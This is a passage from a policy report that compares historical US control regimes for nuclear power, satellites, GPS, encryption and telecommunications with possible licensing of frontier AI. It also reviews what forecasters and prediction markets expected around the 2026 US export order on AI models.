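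GPS falls outside the four regimes because it has no private seller. Its users still have one of the strongest guarantees of access of any technology here, since a federal statute requires the Pentagon to provide the civilian signal worldwide free of charge. If the government ever ran its own frontier model, GPS would be the precedent for giving the public a weaker version than the official one, and for users learning to close the gap in performance.

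### Encryption and the Bernstein case

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Export law treated it as a munition for most of the Cold War, although Americans could always use it at home. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that the government kept encryption weak abroad by generally limiting exported software to 40-bit keys, which the National Security Agency could break easily. The government's own civilian standard used 56-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the standard had 65,536 times as many.

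These export rules also affected Americans. Software companies argued that it was impractical to make separate products for home and abroad. Some did make two versions of their web browsers, but users had to prove they lived in the United States or Canada to download the version with strong encryption, and many Americans settled for the weak one. Anthropic ran into the same problem with Fable 5 in June 2026.

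Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list with an executive order on 15 November 1996, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the order into effect on 30 December. Companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop, within two years, *key recovery* systems, in which a third party holds a spare key that the police can obtain. Businesses and privacy groups objected, and the administration dropped this requirement in 1998.

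By then, Daniel Bernstein was already challenging the export rules in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the licence was a prior restraint. A federal appeals court agreed with him in May 1999. The ruling covered source code, but the judges did not decide whether compiled programs have the same protection.

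In September 1999 the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any strength. The Bureau of Export Administration published the rule, *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), on 14 January 2000. After one technical review, a company could sell strong encryption to private customers anywhere except seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Sales of the most specialised products to foreign governments still needed a licence. Programmers could post source code publicly if they notified the government. Two weeks after the September announcement, the appeals court had agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger panel, and its order cancelled the earlier ruling. After the new rule took effect, the court sent the case back without deciding it, and a judge dismissed what was left in 2003.

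Most encryption exports have therefore been in an open market since 2000. Companies still had to submit their products for review and usually wait 30 days, which gave the government an informal veto. In 2010 the Commerce Department let most companies classify their own products instead, so a stricter definition could date the open market from then.

### What caused the changes

**Foreign substitutes** were present in nearly every case where the government gave up control, though often they were only expected. In 1954 officials feared a Soviet lead in nuclear power that did not yet exist, and the 1994 directive counted foreign satellites that were only planned. Encryption fits this pattern less well. Clinton's 1996 order told officials not to apply the part of export law that relaxes controls when foreign products are available. In 2000, the year Washington freed the exports, the Commerce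 Department was still reporting that few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption and that most of them shared American security concerns. By 2001 it acknowledged that the number of such countries was growing.

**Commercial lobbying** accompanied all the same changes, so its effect is hard to separate from that of foreign competition. Companies complain of foreign rivals because officials listen to that argument. But lobbying cannot explain when the government loosened its controls. Satellite makers won in 1996, then lobbied with much the same arguments for more than a decade after 1999 without success. Demand also mattered. Williamson (1997), in *The Landsat Legacy*, names powerful personal computers and mapping software among the main forces behind the market for satellite images, since businesses had little use for images they could not process.

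**Incidents** caused the two clearest cases of tightening, one after India's nuclear test and the other after the launch failures in China. They changed policy faster than lobbying did, since Congress acted within months of the Loral and Hughes revelations and the companies needed 15 years to undo the result. But the loss of the Korean airliner, whose crew had lacked accurate navigation, led the government to open GPS to civilians. Whether an incident tightens or loosens control depends on whether the public blames access or the lack of it. In AI, a pathogen made with a model's help would strengthen the case for licences. If a hospital could not stop an attack because developers refused to help it, as they refused Hugging Face in July 2026, the case for a duty to serve would be stronger.

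No court forced any of these changes. Bernstein's victory came four months before the government announced that it would free encryption exports, and the risk of losing in the Supreme Court may well have led officials to act sooner. But controls had been loosening since 1996, three House committees had approved a bill to loosen them further, and the government removed the rule before any final judgment. AI companies that hope courts will strike down licensing should expect a lawsuit to add to the pressure, and the administration to settle the matter by changing the rule.

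Whether a control is written into law also affects how long it lasts. The Clinton administration made its encryption rules without Congress and could undo them in three years. Congress wrote the 1999 satellite rule into law, so a later administration could not change it until Congress acted. Lifting the June 2026 order required no vote in Congress. If Congress passes an AI licensing law after a serious incident, businesses should expect the law to outlast the conditions that led to it.

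### Where the comparison with hosted AI fails

Private companies built frontier AI and sold it freely for years, so the movement in 2026 has been towards government control. Technologies that began under state ownership could only stay there or move away from it, so their histories are little help in estimating how often a government puts a private industry under licence. Encryption is the closest parallel to AI, because IBM developed a commercial cipher in the 1970s and sold it while the government treated exports of such products as arms. But export controls were in place before encryption had a mass market of people who could protest.

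The nuclear model also depends on the fact that electricity carries none of the fuel's danger, so everyone can have it. An AI model's answers may themselves be dangerous. If AI were a licensed utility, officials would therefore have to decide which answers, or which customers, the duty to serve covers. Regulators of satellite imaging faced a milder version of this problem, and shutter control let them block images of particular places at particular times. Officials can identify a battlefield on a map much more easily than they can describe every request that might help someone build a virus.

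Frontier AI models are also developed faster than satellites or nuclear stations. A satellite takes years to plan and launch, and a nuclear station often takes a decade, so officials had time to review each one before it went into use. Developers release new AI models every few months, and a competitor may overtake a model before an agency can finish a review on the 120-day satellite timetable. Encryption products changed faster than satellites, which may be one reason officials ended up reviewing each product once but not its customers.

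Materials and machines are also easier to track than digital files. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, for example, but anyone can copy open weights, as they could Bernstein's source code once it was public. The encryption precedent therefore applies better to open weights than to hosted models. The government's position towards a company that hosts a model is closer to its position towards a satellite imaging company. The imaging rules have required permission for 42 years, during which the market grew from no private American satellites to dozens.

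### Years in each regime

The table measures each regime from the year of the law or rule that began it to the year the next regime began, or to 2026. For communications satellites and encryption, it starts with the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, although earlier laws also controlled them. For GPS, it starts with the first satellite. It lists nuclear stations and their fuel separately because Congress allowed private ownership of them ten years apart, and it counts the stations as utilities even though some now sell only wholesale. No technology in the table spent any time under utility access, with a duty to serve and no licence. The table has five changes of regime, in 1954, 1964, 1984, 1992 and 2000, which is a small number for calculating rates.

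| Technology | State ownership | Licensed utility | Licensed access | Open market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power stations | 8 (1946–1954) | 72 (since 1954) | – | – |
| Nuclear fuel | 18 (1946–1964) | – | 62 (since 1964) | – |
| Satellite images | 12 (1972–1984) | 8 (1984–1992) | 34 (since 1992) | – |
| Communications satellites, exports | – | – | 50 (since 1976) | – |
| GPS signal | 48 (since 1978) | – | – | – |
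| Encryption, exports | – | – | 24 (1976–2000) | 26 (since 2000) |

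## Telephones and broadband: a century of common-carrier rules

The telephone, like frontier AI, began as a private service whose owners chose their customers. Since 1910 Congress has required companies that carry calls between states to act as *common carriers*, which must serve the public on reasonable terms. Telephone service is therefore the main historical case of utility access, and none of the technologies that began under state control ever came to be governed this way. Home broadband had the same status for only about three years, under a rule made not by Congress but by an agency whose majority changes with the president.

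### How telephone companies became carriers

Alexander Graham Bell's company held the basic patents until 1893–94 and earned a return of almost 46% on its investment, according to Gabel's *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920*. It served city business districts and mostly neglected homes, suburbs and farms. Federal law did not forbid this, though in 1885 Nebraska's supreme court ordered a telephone company to serve a lawyer it had turned away.

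Independent companies entered the market when the patents expired. By 1907 they had 3.0 million telephones to Bell's 3.1 million, and Bell's average revenue per telephone had fallen from $88 to $43 a year. But Bell often refused to connect its lines with theirs. In 1902, two or more companies operated in 451 of the 1,002 larger towns with telephones, and a shop that wanted to reach everyone had to rent two telephones.

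Competition cut Bell's return to about 8%. In 1907 bankers took control of the company and brought back a former president, Theodore Vail, who began buying up rivals and dropped Bell's old opposition to regulation. That year he told shareholders he saw no serious objection to "public control" that allowed capital a fair return. By 1910 he was asking in exchange for state protection from competitors who served only the profitable customers.

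The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 began as a railway bill. The House committee's hearings included no testimony about telephones, and members added telephone, telegraph and cable companies on the floor. Bell backed the change informally, and the association of independent telephone companies wrote in support because it wanted protection from Bell's below-cost prices. The law, as reprinted in Fetter's *The Interstate Commerce Act*, declared these companies common carriers and required their charges to be just and reasonable, but did not cover calls within a single state. Its clause requiring service on reasonable request covered only "transportation", so a telephone company's duty to accept customers came from its status as a common carrier and the common law behind that status.

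Thirty-one states gave themselves power to regulate local service in the next decade. The federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), did very little, deciding four telephone rate cases in 24 years, none of them important.

### The Kingsbury Commitment

Bell's purchases of its rivals led to complaints and then a federal antitrust suit. On 19 December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, a vice-president of Bell's parent company AT&T, offered a settlement by letter. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, he promised that AT&T would sell its stake of roughly 30% in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies when the ICC objected, and connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. President Wilson wrote in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* that he found it "very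 gratifying that the company should thus volunteer".

Like OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 in 2026, the commitment was not fully voluntary, because the government had other ways to get what it wanted. It gave independent telephone companies access to Bell's network but gave subscribers no new rights. Pai (2013) calls it regulatory capture in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*. AT&T and the independents swapped territories, so the independents survived but customers in any one town lost their choice of company. Pai was not a neutral source, and he later led the repeal of the broadband rules as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). But Gabel, writing in 1969 as a Transportation Department official, also thought that regulation had helped Bell entrench its monopoly.

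The Post Office ran the telephones for a year from August 1918, and in 1921 Congress let competing telephone companies merge. Many independents wanted this because some were close to bankruptcy and Bell was the obvious buyer. The Interstate Commerce Commission approved 271 of the 274 acquisitions it considered up to 1934, according to History of Computer Communications.

### What the 1934 Act added

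The Communications Act of 1934 moved telephone regulation from the ICC to the new FCC and spelled out the duties that the 1910 law had left vague. Carriers had to provide service on reasonable request, publish their prices and avoid unreasonable discrimination. Pai describes this as a bargain in which Congress accepted Bell's monopoly and got full rate regulation in return.

Many American homes had no telephone despite carriers' duty to serve. The share of farms with a telephone fell from 38.7% in 1920 to 25.0% in 1940, according to USDA's *Telephone-Farms Reporting, by Divisions and States*, and in 1960 about one household in five still had none. That duty covers only people who can pay and whom a carrier's lines can reasonably reach. Rural telephone service also required low-interest government loans, which Congress provided from 1949.

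### The line between transmission and computing

By the 1960s companies were selling computer processing over telephone lines, and it was unclear whether this made them carriers too. The FCC opened an inquiry in November 1966. Telephone companies wanted it to regulate either everyone who offered similar services or nobody.

Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, describes three attempts at an answer. In *Computer I* the FCC tried to separate the computers that ran the network from the computers at the end of the line. That became difficult once one machine could do both jobs, so in *Computer II*, in 1980, it classified services instead:

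- A **basic service** is plain transmission, such as a telephone call. Carrier duties applied to it.
- An **enhanced service** is anything more than transmission, even if the customer only looks up stored information. The FCC left these unregulated.

A travel agent who telephoned an airline used a basic service, and one who searched the airline's timetable by computer used an enhanced one. Companies that ran such databases could refuse customers, but the telephone company had to sell those companies the same transmission that it used for its own enhanced services. AT&T could offer enhanced services only through a separate subsidiary. *Computer III* kept the two categories but replaced the separate subsidiary with lighter safeguards. Cannon concludes that the inquiries contributed to the internet's success.

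### The break-up and the 1996 Act

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and the settlement took effect in 1984. According to Field, in *Communications*, it grouped 22 local telephone companies into seven regional ones and cut AT&T's assets from $150 billion to $34 billion. AT&T kept long distance, equipment and its laboratories. Customers' rights to service did not change, but the local companies now had to give AT&T's long-distance rivals connections equal to AT&T's own. The settlement also let AT&T enter the computer business, which a 1956 antitrust settlement had kept it out of.

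Congress also wanted competition in local calls. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the established local companies to lease parts of their networks and sell wholesale service to rivals, and gave the regional companies a way into the long-distance market. Pai notes that few households ever bought service from the competitors this created.

The 1996 Act also turned the FCC's two categories into law under new names. A *telecommunications service* moves information between points the user chooses without changing its form or content. An *information service* offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available information". A company is a common carrier only to the extent that it sells telecommunications services. Congress also let the FCC stop enforcing carrier rules it found unnecessary.

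No one repealed the old common-carrier duty, but it has covered less and less of what people use. Pai counted 33.6 million Americans who had given up copper lines in four years, and 42 million who subscribed to internet calling, which the FCC had never classified as a carrier service.

### Broadband's changes of status

In 1998 the FCC classified telephone companies' new high-speed lines as a telecommunications service because they only carried data to an internet provider. Cable companies sold the line and the internet access together. The FCC decided in 2002 that this package was an information service, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in *Brand X* (2005). The FCC then reclassified telephone companies' broadband as an information service too.

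By that time the FCC worried that broadband companies would block or slow particular websites. It tried to stop them without classifying them as carriers, but a federal appeals court rejected its attempts in 2010 and 2014, holding in the second case that such rules amounted to carrier duties. To impose the rules, the FCC therefore had to reclassify broadband as a carrier service, which it did in 2015.

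| Year | Decision | Broadband's status |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | FCC under Bush, for cable | Information service |
| 2005 | Supreme Court, in *Brand X* | Information service |
| 2015 | FCC under Obama | Carrier |
| 2017 | FCC under Trump | Information service, from 2018 |
| 2024 | FCC under Biden | Carrier, but the order never took effect |
| January 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Information service |

In 2015 the FCC applied a light version of common-carrier rules to broadband. Providers could not block or slow lawful content or take payment to favour it, but the FCC chose not to regulate their prices.

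Courts upheld both the 2015 order and its repeal because, under the Supreme Court's *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Court ended that doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*, two months after the FCC reinstated the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that the 2024 order was the first on this question to reach a court that had to decide for itself what the statute meant.

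### What the Sixth Circuit decided

The Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) relies on the words "offering of a capability". Under its reading, a broadband company provides an information service if it offers customers the ability to retrieve information, as a connection to Netflix or Google does, even if the company processes none itself.

The FCC objected that under this reading, telephone companies would also offer an information service, since callers learn things from each other. The judges answered that a telephone company only transmits what the speaker creates, while broadband gives customers access to data already stored on computers. They also held that *Brand X* did not bind them because it had approved a different order, though they reached the same result. The full court declined to rehear the case in March 2025, and in August the rules' supporters decided not to appeal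 to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *In re*.

The ruling makes it harder for any agency to impose a duty to serve on a new technology by reinterpreting an old law. Since 2024 an agency has needed the best reading of the law, not just a plausible one. It may also face the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts demand clear authority from Congress for rules of great economic or political importance. The judges who suspended the FCC's order in August 2024 thought this doctrine probably applied, though the final opinion did not rule on it.

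The FCC would find it harder to classify hosted AI as a carrier service than it did broadband. "Generating" is the first verb in the definition of an information service. In the same order that tried to make broadband a carrier service, the FCC listed cloud computing and "machine learning capabilities" among the information services that websites offer, and the court said everyone agreed with that classification. The Communications Act is therefore a poor basis for regulating either AI developers or cloud companies as carriers.

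The same change affects export licensing less, because courts rarely review export decisions. An administration can try to restrict a model under its existing export powers, but it would probably need a vote in Congress to guarantee access to one.

States are the main alternative to federal regulation. California, Washington and New York have net neutrality rules, and the Congressional Research Service doubts that the FCC can override such rules once it has no authority of its own over broadband. A state access rule for AI would not have to fit the federal categories, although developers would probably sue.

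### Is a model a line or a service?

A hosted model is an enhanced service under the legal test because it generates new content in response to a question, whereas a telephone company delivers the words it receives. The model's provider also chooses how it answers and what it refuses. Even a company that only passes requests on to other firms' models is hard to describe as a carrier if it chooses the model.

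The economic comparison is less favourable to model developers. Regulators could leave enhanced services unregulated partly because their sellers had guaranteed access to the telephone lines they used. A firm that builds legal software on Claude depends on Anthropic much as the old database companies depended on AT&T, and Anthropic, like AT&T, also sells products that compete with its customers'. Here the model is the basic layer and the application is the enhanced one. Proposals for equal access to models rely on this comparison, but a court applying the 1996 definitions would not use it.

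The comparison is weaker where customers can change suppliers. A database company in 1980 usually had to rely on one local telephone company to carry its calls to customers, whereas a software firm can often switch to another AI model.

### When duties arrive, and what removes them

Federal common-carrier duties reached telephone companies 33 years after the first commercial telephone in 1877. In 1908 there was still only about one telephone for every 14 Americans. For broadband the delay was about 19 years from the first cable services, and roughly eight years from when half of adults had it at home. Telephone companies' high-speed lines, however, had carrier status almost from the start because they fitted an existing category. Hosted AI fits the category that carries no such duties, so the longer delays are the better guide to when it might be covered, and ChatGPT was only four years old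 in November 2026.

Monopoly only partly explains when common-carrier rules arrived. Bell had no federal common-carrier duty while it had a monopoly, and acquired one when it had about half the country's telephones and was buying the rest. When the FCC applied the rules to broadband in 2015, many homes had only one or two providers, but that had been true for years. The FCC's court defeats and its Democratic majority better explain the date. In AI, a leading developer buying its competitors would be a stronger sign that utility rules are coming than a large market share.

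Whether companies wanted regulation mattered more. Vail accepted it because he expected it to protect Bell from competitors, and the independents thought it would protect them from Bell. Regulators imposed duties on broadband companies without offering such protection, and the companies sued. If an AI developer followed Vail's example and offered to serve all customers at published prices in return for limits on new entrants, a forecaster should considerably raise the probability of utility-style access.

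The president's party changed in 2009, 2017 and 2021, and after each change the FCC reversed broadband's status by a party-line vote. This took Obama's FCC six years, after it first tried weaker rules. Trump's took 11 months, and Biden's took more than three years because it had no Democratic majority until late 2023. Telephone companies, by contrast, have been common carriers under federal law since 1910, under both parties. After *Loper Bright*, a new FCC majority can no longer expect to restore broadband's carrier status by itself, so a forecaster should expect fewer reversals and give more weight to what Congress and the states do.

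The table counts years from a service's commercial start, or from *Computer II* for enhanced services, to 2026. It omits the 2024 order, which never took effect. It classifies telephones as utility access throughout, although the 1934 Act also required FCC approval for new interstate lines, and a stricter classification would make them a licensed utility from that year. The 2015 and 2018 decisions each appear in two rows, so counting each decision once gives six separate changes of regime.

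| Service | Open market | Utility access | State operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate telephone calls | 33 (1877–1910) | 115 (1910–1918, since 1919) | 1 (1918–1919) |
| Enhanced services | 46 (since 1980) | – | – |
| Cable broadband | 27 (1996–2015, since 2018) | 3 (2015–2018) | – |
| Telephone companies' broadband lines | 18 (2005–2015, since 2018) | 10 (1998–2005, 2015–2018) | – |

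## What forecasters have predicted, and how they did

Since at least 2023, expert panels, online crowds and betting markets have estimated the chances that the US government will license frontier models, restrict their export or take over a company that builds them. Most of their questions were about new laws or general rules, so the export order of 12 June 2026, which came in a letter to one company, settled few of them.

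### Resolution criteria and base rates

Forecasting sites attach *resolution criteria* to each question, written rules that decide the answer, so that forecasts can be judged right or wrong. In May 2026 the betting exchange Kalshi offered contracts on whether Trump would order a federal review of AI models before their release. According to Octagon's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* (2026), the president had to sign the action himself, and actions by cabinet members would not count. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter a month later therefore could not have settled those contracts, regardless of its effect on Anthropic's customers.

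A *base rate*, or how often something happened in comparable past cases, gives a forecaster a starting point, but it depends on which cases the forecaster considers comparable. Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, examined how often the government had led the projects behind 35 American innovations. The share was 23% for past AI systems, 40% for general-purpose technologies, 57% for technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 63% for ambitious scientific projects and 78% for very expensive ones. Advanced AI belongs in all five groups. When the researchers weighted the groups equally, their statistical model gave an estimate of 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%.

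### A government project to build advanced AI

Anderson-Samways and Delaney, who published through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, collected these cases for a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts had worked at places such as the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and large AI companies. The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each participant made a forecast alone, then saw the others' figures and reasons under pseudonyms, looked at the historical data, discussed the disagreements and forecast again. The organisers averaged the final forecasts without asking participants to agree.

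The participants assumed that by the end of 2035 someone in the United States had built the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, and estimated the chance that a government-led project had built it. The average estimate was 34%, with 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the policy experts. The participants thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium of laboratories, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor at 9%. They gave 4% to nationalising a company partway through and 3% to legally compelling one to do the work.

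The participants ended well below the 59% that the historical data suggested. Among their reasons were that a tenfold speed-up in research might not attract enough attention for Washington to act in time, and that Congress might not want to pay for a huge project. Discussion barely changed their views, since their first answers accounted for about 90% of the variation in their last ones. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%, so the participants themselves considered 34% a rough figure.

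It also measures something narrower than government control of access. A project counted only if officials could decide when to start and stop training and received the finished model to use as they chose. Anderson-Samways and Delaney excluded a case in which the president could halt any training run for safety reasons but the company deployed its own model. None of the bills before Congress in December 2026 would therefore count. But a contractor on a government-led project could keep a copy of the model and might still sell access to an insurer.

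Metaculus, a site that combines the predictions of many volunteers, has a broader question with a nearer deadline. *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers the years before 2029 and also counts control of a single AI project. The forecast was 20% in November 2025, with 82 forecasters, and had risen to 23% by 4 June 2026. A takeover of one weak company would presumably be enough for a yes without affecting access to the best models, so the chance of state ownership at the frontier should be lower.

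### Licences, vetoes and export controls before June

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel came closest to predicting when a government would restrict a release. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, which surveys AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and closed two days before the order. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030.

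Forecasters who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview showed that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They expected the first opportunity to restrict access to come with the EU's new enforcement powers, in force from August 2026. Forecasters who expected a later restriction thought companies' voluntary restraint would make state action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. The second group was partly wrong, because in June Anthropic refused a voluntary withdrawal and received an order the same day.

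Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, were readier to expect licensing. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* stood at 44% for a licence requirement by 2028, with 22 traders. Its *Will the US implement software export controls for frontier AI models* stood at 77% for controls by 2028, with 23 traders. One trader argued that the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights had already settled that question. If others agreed, the 77% partly reflected their view of that rule rather than a forecast of new controls. The April page also showed 22% for export controls on some generative AI software before 2027, which was probably the closest forecast of the June order.

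Metaculus forecasters gave much lower probabilities to similar events. The question closest to a permission requirement is Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025). In November 2025, its 72 forecasters gave a 10% chance that the government would have this power over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. A month earlier, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance to mandatory federal safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. By contrast, Manifold traders in April 2026 gave an 82% chance to testing requirements by 2028.

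| Event | Manifold, April 2026 | Metaculus, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | 44% (licence to develop, by 2028) | 10% (veto on deployment, before 2028) |
| Required tests | 82% (by 2028) | 25% (before 20 January 2029) |

Some of this gap comes from differences in dates and wording, and White House interest in testing grew between autumn and April, after Mythos Preview appeared. But these factors can't fully explain a 57-point difference on required tests. Play-money traders also have little reason to correct a price when the market won't pay out for years, because doing so ties up their stake until then. The Metaculus figures deserve more weight, but the 10% forecast there predates both the June order and the MONITOR Act's licensing plan, so a reasonable starting point is now somewhat higher.

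Earlier forecasters expected any controls to be narrow. In an undated copy of Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?*, 13 forecasters gave 89% to restrictions on some entities and only 5% to a ban on transfers to everyone outside the United States, with exceptions by licence. The June order had roughly the scope of that ban, though it came after the question's deadline and also covered hosted access. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), which had the same deadline, stood at 1.9% with 93 forecasters. The Commerce Department took a very similar step five and a half months after that deadline.

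### How the wording decided the June result

The June order came three days after Anthropic released its models on 9 June, so the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that it had not restricted an initial release, as the panel's question required. Two weeks later, the government did limit the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but through a request that OpenAI could lawfully refuse. The institute said it would watch that case. If it requires a binding directive, neither episode will count, although customers lost access to a new model in the first and had to wait for one in the second.

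RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered controls on frontier AI development until 31 July 2026. To qualify, controls had to be legally enforceable and "apply broadly", not just to a single country or entity. Lutnick's letter was a legally enforceable export control that reached every country, but it did not qualify because it bound only one company. Biden's rule on model weights would have had the right form, but it fell outside the question's time window.

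The June letter also fell outside Manifold's question, because it required a licence to *supply* two models to foreigners, while traders were betting on a licence to *develop* models. On a strict reading, even the MONITOR Act would not settle that market, because a developer could still train a model without permission and would need approval only to release it. The 44% is therefore not the chance that an insurer will be buying government-approved models by 2028.

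The most popular question, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, asked whether a law or executive order in 2026 would impose a new safety requirement on private developers. Access controls count only if the requirement depends on a model's general capability. A Manifold market on the same question stood at 37% in January, with three traders, and at 26% in May, with 34. In late July, Metaculus stood at 21%, with 820 forecasters. The probability was therefore lower after the government had forced two models offline than at the start of the year. Metaculus listed the "watered down" executive order of 2 June, which made review voluntary, as a reason for the fall. The commerce secretary's letter of 12 June restricted access, but it is neither a statute nor an executive order. The question will resolve no unless Congress or Trump acts before 1 January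 2027.

The same executive order confused traders on Polymarket, another betting exchange. Each contract there pays a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 18 cents implies a chance of about 18%. One contract would pay if Trump created or directed a federal process by 30 June for reviewing the public release of new models. Its price was 18 cents on 31 May, according to Orrery (2026), which tracks Polymarket's prices. On 2 June, when Trump signed the order, the price reached 94 cents, then fell to 69 within an hour, probably because traders had found out that the review was voluntary. Polymarket's rules excluded non-binding statements, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by May 31?*, but a binding order to set up a voluntary review is hard to classify under that rule. In late June, a similar contract with a July deadline was still priced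 at only 59 cents, according to Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by July 31?*.

A version of the contract that ended on 31 May had drawn far more money, $169,000 from 668 traders. Trump had been expected to sign the order in May, but Whitford (2026) reported in *Trump AI order with voluntary model review ends weeks of speculation* that he postponed it over worries about stifling innovation. He signed it two days after that contract's deadline, so traders who were right about the policy still lost.

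### What traders expected after the order

Prediction markets soon opened on whether Anthropic's models would return. In mid-June, Kalshi put the chance of customers regaining access to Fable 5 at 57% before 1 July, 67% before 10 July and 75% before 17 July. Access returned on 1 July, a day too late for the first deadline but in time for the other two. On Polymarket, a contract that ran until 3 July cost about 24 cents on 30 June, and Orrery had it at 99 cents the next day. The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June, without Fable 5, may explain the low price. The outcome depended on a few officials, and traders learned of their decision at the same time as the public.

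Several Manifold users created markets on whether the government would repeat its treatment of Anthropic. The broadest, *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026), counts a binding order against a single company even if officials later withdraw it. *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* also requires a legal obligation. *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release* requires only a request, since it was meant to capture anything comparable to Anthropic's treatment. *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) requires a statute or final agency rule, and its criteria exclude the 12 June letter by name.

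| Event before 2027 | Traders | Probability | Would an order like June's count? | Would a request like GPT-5.6's count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New binding restriction on a different US model | 23 | 52% | Yes | No |
| Legal mandate restricting an OpenAI or xAI model | 5 | 40% | Yes | No |
| OpenAI delays or withdraws a model on US demand | 4 | 20% | Yes, against OpenAI | Yes |
| Statute or final rule for models like Mythos 5 | 7 | 35% | No | No |

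The prices on the two OpenAI questions are hard to reconcile. A US order restricting one of OpenAI's general models would settle both questions, while a request would settle only the one about US demands. Yet traders thought a legal mandate was twice as likely. The mandate question also covers xAI and other governments, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all 20 points.

Of the four events, traders had considered US demands the least likely, but as of early December the limited launch of GPT-5.6 should settle that question with a yes. The other three will end with a no unless the last weeks of the year bring a surprise or a confidential letter comes to light. No order against another American model is publicly known, and Congress has passed no law on models like Mythos 5. Right after a dramatic order, traders overestimated the chance of another binding one and underestimated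 how much officials could get by asking.

### How much weight the forecasts deserve

Many of these prices depend on very few people. In June one automated trader moved Manifold's market on further orders from 50% to about 57% by betting 146 units of play money. Kalshi's contract on a review order by the end of the year rose from 37% to 66% on 5 May, after a report that the White House was considering tighter controls, and fell back to 48% the next day. By 9 May people had traded only about $2,500 of it, so its price reflected a few traders' reactions to the news.

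The record on AI policy is short, and most of the questions were easy. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* ended at a 1% chance of a federal law regulating AI before 2026, and no such law passed, but the crowd made that last estimate when Congress had almost no time left. In Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), thirty forecasters gave an 88.5% chance that Biden's AI order would be revoked or amended before November 2028, and it was. Manifold's *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* did worse. It still stood at 21% in June 2025, six months before the deadline, and neither government introduced such a licence.

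Forecasters have done worse on AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from an earlier tournament. Superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models reached on three standard tests, and 2.3% to a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Subject experts did better on the three tests but also underestimated progress. Officials restrict models when they become dangerous, so if forecasters still underestimate the pace of progress, they will also tend to expect restrictions too late, unless safeguards improve just as fast.

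An accident could change the odds of tighter controls more than a new model could. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If one happens, they gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, or roughly 16% overall. In a 2023 workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, participants gave a 10% chance that the United States would limit training compute by 2025 if no moderate AI catastrophe came first, and 30% if one did. Each figure came from about five or six people, so the tripling is more informative than the exact percentages. It is consistent with the history of nuclear and satellite exports, where Congress tightened controls after incidents abroad.

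Participants in the same workshop gave a 7% chance to "API restrictions" by 2027, by which they meant rules to stop AI agents from calling models in order to improve themselves. The June order therefore neither confirms nor refutes their forecast.

The panel and the Metaculus crowds are the best of these sources because they involve more people than most of the markets, and the panel also recorded why its members disagreed. The long-dated Manifold prices are of little use except as a list of events that someone thought worth asking about. RAND has ended its forecasting programme and keeps the site as an archive, so it will produce no new forecasts there.

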